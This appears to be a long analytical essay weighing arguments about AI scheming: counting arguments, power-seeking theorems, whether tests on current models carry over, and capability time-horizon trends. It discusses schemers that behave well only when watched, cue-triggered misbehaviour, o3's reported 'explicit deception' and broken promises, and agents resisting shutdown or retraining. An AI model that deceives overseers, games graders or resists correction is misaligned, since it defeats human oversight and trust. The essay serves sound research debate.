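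In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions get most other sums wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

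Networks can memorise their training examples without learning to generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to those of good ones, yet ordinary gradient descent reliably avoided them. Belrose and Pope conclude that gradient descent is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit the training data. They think almost every argument for scheming mistakenly treats it as one, and that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

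Hubinger replied that the parody counts the wrong things. He counts the ways of implementing a function, just as the file example counts programs. A short program that draws a straight line leaves room for an enormous number of versions padded with useless code, whereas a program that memorises every point leaves less room. Counting implementations therefore predicts that networks will generalise. On this view, a counting argument is sound so long as the training process supplies the weights.

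Nobody knows the weights well enough to say whether they favour schemers. One commenter argued that they might, because a short program could specify only that the system pursues some goal and leave the goal itself to random bits. Almost any goal would do, since a capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is. But a schemer also needs to keep track of what is true, what it is pretending and when to stop pretending, which takes extra computation. Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage outweighs any advantage from a simpler goal.

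Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about the weights. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. This argument is better than the parody, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 percent. Training data can lead networks to learn abrupt switches, as happened with the models that misbehaved only in response to a cue. And although gradient descent's success at addition shows that it finds patterns that carry over to similar problems, a schemer would also have learned such a pattern, namely pursuing its own goal by whatever means the situation allows.

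The parody works better against the general claim that developers can't get what they train for because so many other rules fit the data. In the CoinRun experiments, researchers moved the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels, and the agent learned to go for the coin. Many strange rules would also have fit those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

### Bob's dinner

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He distinguishes a strict counting argument, which treats every model that scores well as equally likely, from a hazy one. The hazy version is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so unless we have a good reason to think training would avoid them all, we should give the possibility substantial weight. Carlsmith finds only the hazy version persuasive, and admits that it is informal and unprincipled.

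Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob ate. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is about 91 percent. If every cuisine is equally likely, it is 33 percent. Neither figure is much use if Bob loves Mexican food. Before learning anything about Bob, Carlsmith would still give weight to the number of Chinese restaurants, and he asks Belrose and Pope what they would do instead. In another of his examples, Bob went golfing although the town had ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. That shows Bob likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Similarly, learning that gradient descent avoids memorising sums gives us some evidence about its preferences, but not necessarily about its preference for honest models.

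Carlsmith also has a good argument against relying too heavily on large numbers. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps have to favour the honest model. If a schemer and an honest model would receive exactly the same reward, a million steps that select only for reward would not separate them.

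The rest of his report is an example of a detailed object-level argument. Carlsmith says a schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and believe that scoring well now will help it or other AI systems gain power. Each condition can be assessed on separate evidence. For example, training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead a model to give up reward in the current episode, and developers could search for such goals and penalise them on purpose. But a company that trains a model to make money over a whole year is encouraging it to plan far ahead.

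Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent, assuming, among other things, that the systems are goal-directed and trained with methods like those of 2023. He says the number is a gut estimate. He also thinks a fairly large part of the overall case rests on some version of the counting argument, so the detail in his analysis leaves the most important premise about as uncertain as it was.

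### What is the right thing to count?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, uses a puzzle about circles to explain the problem. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a straight line drawn at random joins two points on the edge. The puzzle is how often the line is longer than a side of the triangle, and the post gives three ways of choosing the line.

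- If you pick both ends at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the line through that point at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole circle, the answer is 1/4.

All three methods treat something as equally likely, and none of them is a mistake. The question has no answer until someone specifies the method for drawing the line. Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that people could accept depends on how one describes goals and on how training selects among them.

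A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The post's writer answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. He argued that most DNA sequences that would produce a creature as clever as a mouse would probably produce one with no legs, yet nearly all clever land animals have legs because evolution selected for legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that selects as strongly for not killing people. He accepted that counting provides some evidence, and this seems right, because hitting a target that is small on every reasonable description takes some effort.

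Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a harsher comparison, likening counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise by chance because so few of the possible sequences work. But evolution doesn't draw whole proteins at random. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 percent alike, so a small change to one can produce the other. Gyges thinks AI developers likewise search near systems they already have, using data full of human concerns. This is an effective reply to anyone who imagines drawing a mind at random, but it leaves open whether the nearby systems that score well are safe. A system that behaves well only when watched might be very close to one that always does.

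Barnett and colleagues' example of a coworker sharing cookies at the office raises the same problem. Most of the possible goals behind sharing them aren't generous, but we can judge how likely each goal is from our experience of coworkers. For an AI system, we would have to judge this from knowledge of its training and tests of its behaviour, and people disagree about how much of either we have.

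### What does the power-seeking theorem prove?

A theorem may look safer than a counting argument because nobody can dispute a valid proof. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) contains the best-known one in this debate. It considers an agent in a simple mathematical world with a finite number of states. The agent knows which state it is in and how its actions lead to others, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The agent's power in a state is, roughly, the reward it could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions.

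Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it ends up in state A and stays there. If it goes right, it can choose to stay in B, C or D. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Going left is optimal only if A has the largest reward, as it does in 6 of the 24 arrangements. Going right is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters of the total.

Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swapping rewards. If an arrangement of rewards makes left the better choice, exchanging the rewards of A and B makes right the better choice. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so right must be optimal in at least half of all arrangements. The proof covers a wide class of worlds in which one action keeps more options open than another. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022),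 showed that further symmetries of this kind can strengthen the tendency, and raised the share to at least three-quarters in a small example.

If A is the state of being switched off, an optimal agent would avoid it under most arrangements of reward. People who worry about AI cite this as mathematical support for the idea that systems with very different goals would all resist shutdown.

But "most" here means most ways of shuffling the rewards, each counted equally, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. If they gave the largest reward for finishing a job and switching off, the optimal agent would go left every time, and the theorem would still be true. Predicting what a real system would do requires knowing which rewards developers choose and what a network learns from them. The proof provides neither, so the argument has the same gap as before.

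The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training doesn't produce perfect ones. As Turner himself later argued, a network that training has shaped with rewards may not pursue reward at all. (A weaker agent might still look for power, but this theorem doesn't prove that it would.)

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that power-seeking theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Part of the difficulty is that "power" in these theorems means, roughly, keeping more options open. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket gains power in this sense without taking anything from anyone. A further argument is needed to show why an AI system would keep its options open by overpowering people instead of by some harmless means.

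Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, used decision theory to ask what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He found no general tendency for them to acquire resources or improve themselves. He concluded that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. Still, the tendency to preserve desires is a reason to expect some systems to resist retraining.

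Optimists can misuse theorems as well. Gyges describes the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. It would be a mistake to infer that no method of training AI can be better than guessing, because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems, and some methods solve them much better than others.

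### Do today's models tell us about later ones?

Experiments on existing models avoid the problem of how to weight the possible models, because training has already produced one. If researchers can check whether that model lies, they don't need to know how many dishonest models could have fitted the data. They still need some reason to think the result will hold for later systems.

Thane Ruthenis argues that there is very little reason to think arguments are more reliable when they avoid analogy. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, he says the traditional worry was about systems that understand the world and plan as people do, but with much more power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.) Humans and some groups of humans are the only known systems that understand and plan this way. If experiments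 show that language models don't plot, he takes this as evidence that they are a different kind of system, not that a truly general system would be safe. He compares drawing conclusions about AGI from such experiments to studying gorilla brains to win a philosophical debate with a person.

Ruthenis thinks that whatever keeps language models safe also limits what they can do. He wrote that if the training set-up stayed the same, developers could make the models a thousand times larger without creating a threat to humanity, but the models would never make great discoveries on their own. He feared that developers would remove the limit with a change that looked small and keep believing that their systems were safe. They might not look for hidden plans because they had long ago concluded that such systems can't have any.

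Later events support this warning better than his claim that we can learn almost nothing from current models. Developers did change how they train models by adding far more reinforcement learning, and later models have shown some of the behaviour he thought language models would lack. For example, the o3 snapshot planned and carried out what it called "explicit deception". Ruthenis could reply that heavy reinforcement learning was exactly the kind of change he meant. But o3 developed from earlier language models, and researchers could watch the change during training, which doesn't fit well with a sharp division between safe language models and dangerous general systems.

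His argument also depends on an analogy. To show that powerful minds come into conflict, he points to religious persecution, colonisation and political feuds. This list leaves out the cases that went well, just as citing the chimpanzee without the golden retriever does. People with different values also trade, marry and live next door to one another, and he doesn't say how often each outcome occurs.

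A reviewer of the post agreed that success with today's AI doesn't show that alignment is easy, but thought Ruthenis had overstated his case, because today's models do so many different tasks well that they have probably captured some of what makes the human brain work. In the most dangerous situation, the reviewer wrote, an AI would pursue a complicated goal, make real-world decisions that nobody can simulate properly in training, and be capable enough to cause a catastrophe by getting one of them wrong. No system had been in that situation at the time, so good results could not show how a system would behave in it.

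Barnett and colleagues take the opposite view to Ruthenis. They think millions of conversations with AI models in new situations should count for more than a theoretical link between gradient descent and evolution. There is a good case for this, because tests of language models involve the real training method and real human text, and later systems will probably share at least some of both. By the likelihood-ratio test, a modest result from a language model can be stronger evidence than a dramatic one from a source whose mechanism differs in several important ways.

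However, running more tests doesn't remove the doubt about whether they carry over. Suppose someone gives even odds that a future system will be safe, and also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that tests on current models tell us anything about it. Imagine that the models then pass so many tests that safety would be certain if the results carried over. If good results don't make it any more likely that the tests carry over, this person's confidence can rise only to

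0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent

A thousand more tests of the same kind would not increase confidence further. Researchers would have to test whether results carry over to later models, for example by using results from one generation to predict the next and then checking the predictions. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise far more often than the early one when the grader rewarded finishing the task, so tests early in that training run would have been a poor guide to the model's behavior at the end.

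In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls theoretical arguments like his "somewhat useful" for deciding which experiments to run and as evidence where good data are missing, and says researchers should gather as much data as they can. An analogy can also help researchers choose experiments. For example, thinking about children who behave well only in front of adults gives researchers a good reason to test how models behave when they don't know that anyone is watching.

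### How much depends on where the line starts?

Trends connect measurements of today's models to predictions about later ones. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

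METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. It also gave different doubling times for different periods. The right-hand column extends each trend for two years from 320 minutes.

| Years included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 13 times | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | about 250 hours |
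| Since 2024 | 89 days | 294 times | about 1,570 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,570 hours is about nine months of full-time work. All three forecasts use the same measurements and formula, but the formula doesn't determine which year to start from. Starting in 2019 provides more data, but includes models that developers built in quite different ways. If the data starts in 2024, it covers recent methods, but there is less of it, so a few unusual models can change the slope a lot. This is again a choice between a broad reference class and a narrow one.

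Measurement errors matter less in this case. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20 percent reduction means that models reach any given horizon only about a month later.

Newer estimates fall between the extremes. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, or about 128 days, using the stricter standard of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. But the trend has become harder to check because current tests can't reliably measure the most capable models. In the same month METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

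Even a perfectly reliable trend in ability would not show how AI systems will use that ability. A system that can do nine months of software work might be more useful or more dangerous than one that can do two weeks of it, depending on that use. A trend in misbehaviour would be more relevant, but tests for misbehaviour keep changing, and models may get better at recognising when they are being tested.

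Asking experts, who can weigh many kinds of evidence, may avoid the need to choose a line. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The definition of AGI was demanding, since it required AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

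The institute has also compared forecasts with results, and says recent benchmark scores suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to move the 2050 date much earlier. A model can pass a benchmark long before it can do a whole job, so experts who underestimated the scores may still be right about jobs. Correcting the date for past errors also assumes that experts will keep erring in the same direction, and they may not, especially after seeing how far their earlier forecasts fell short.
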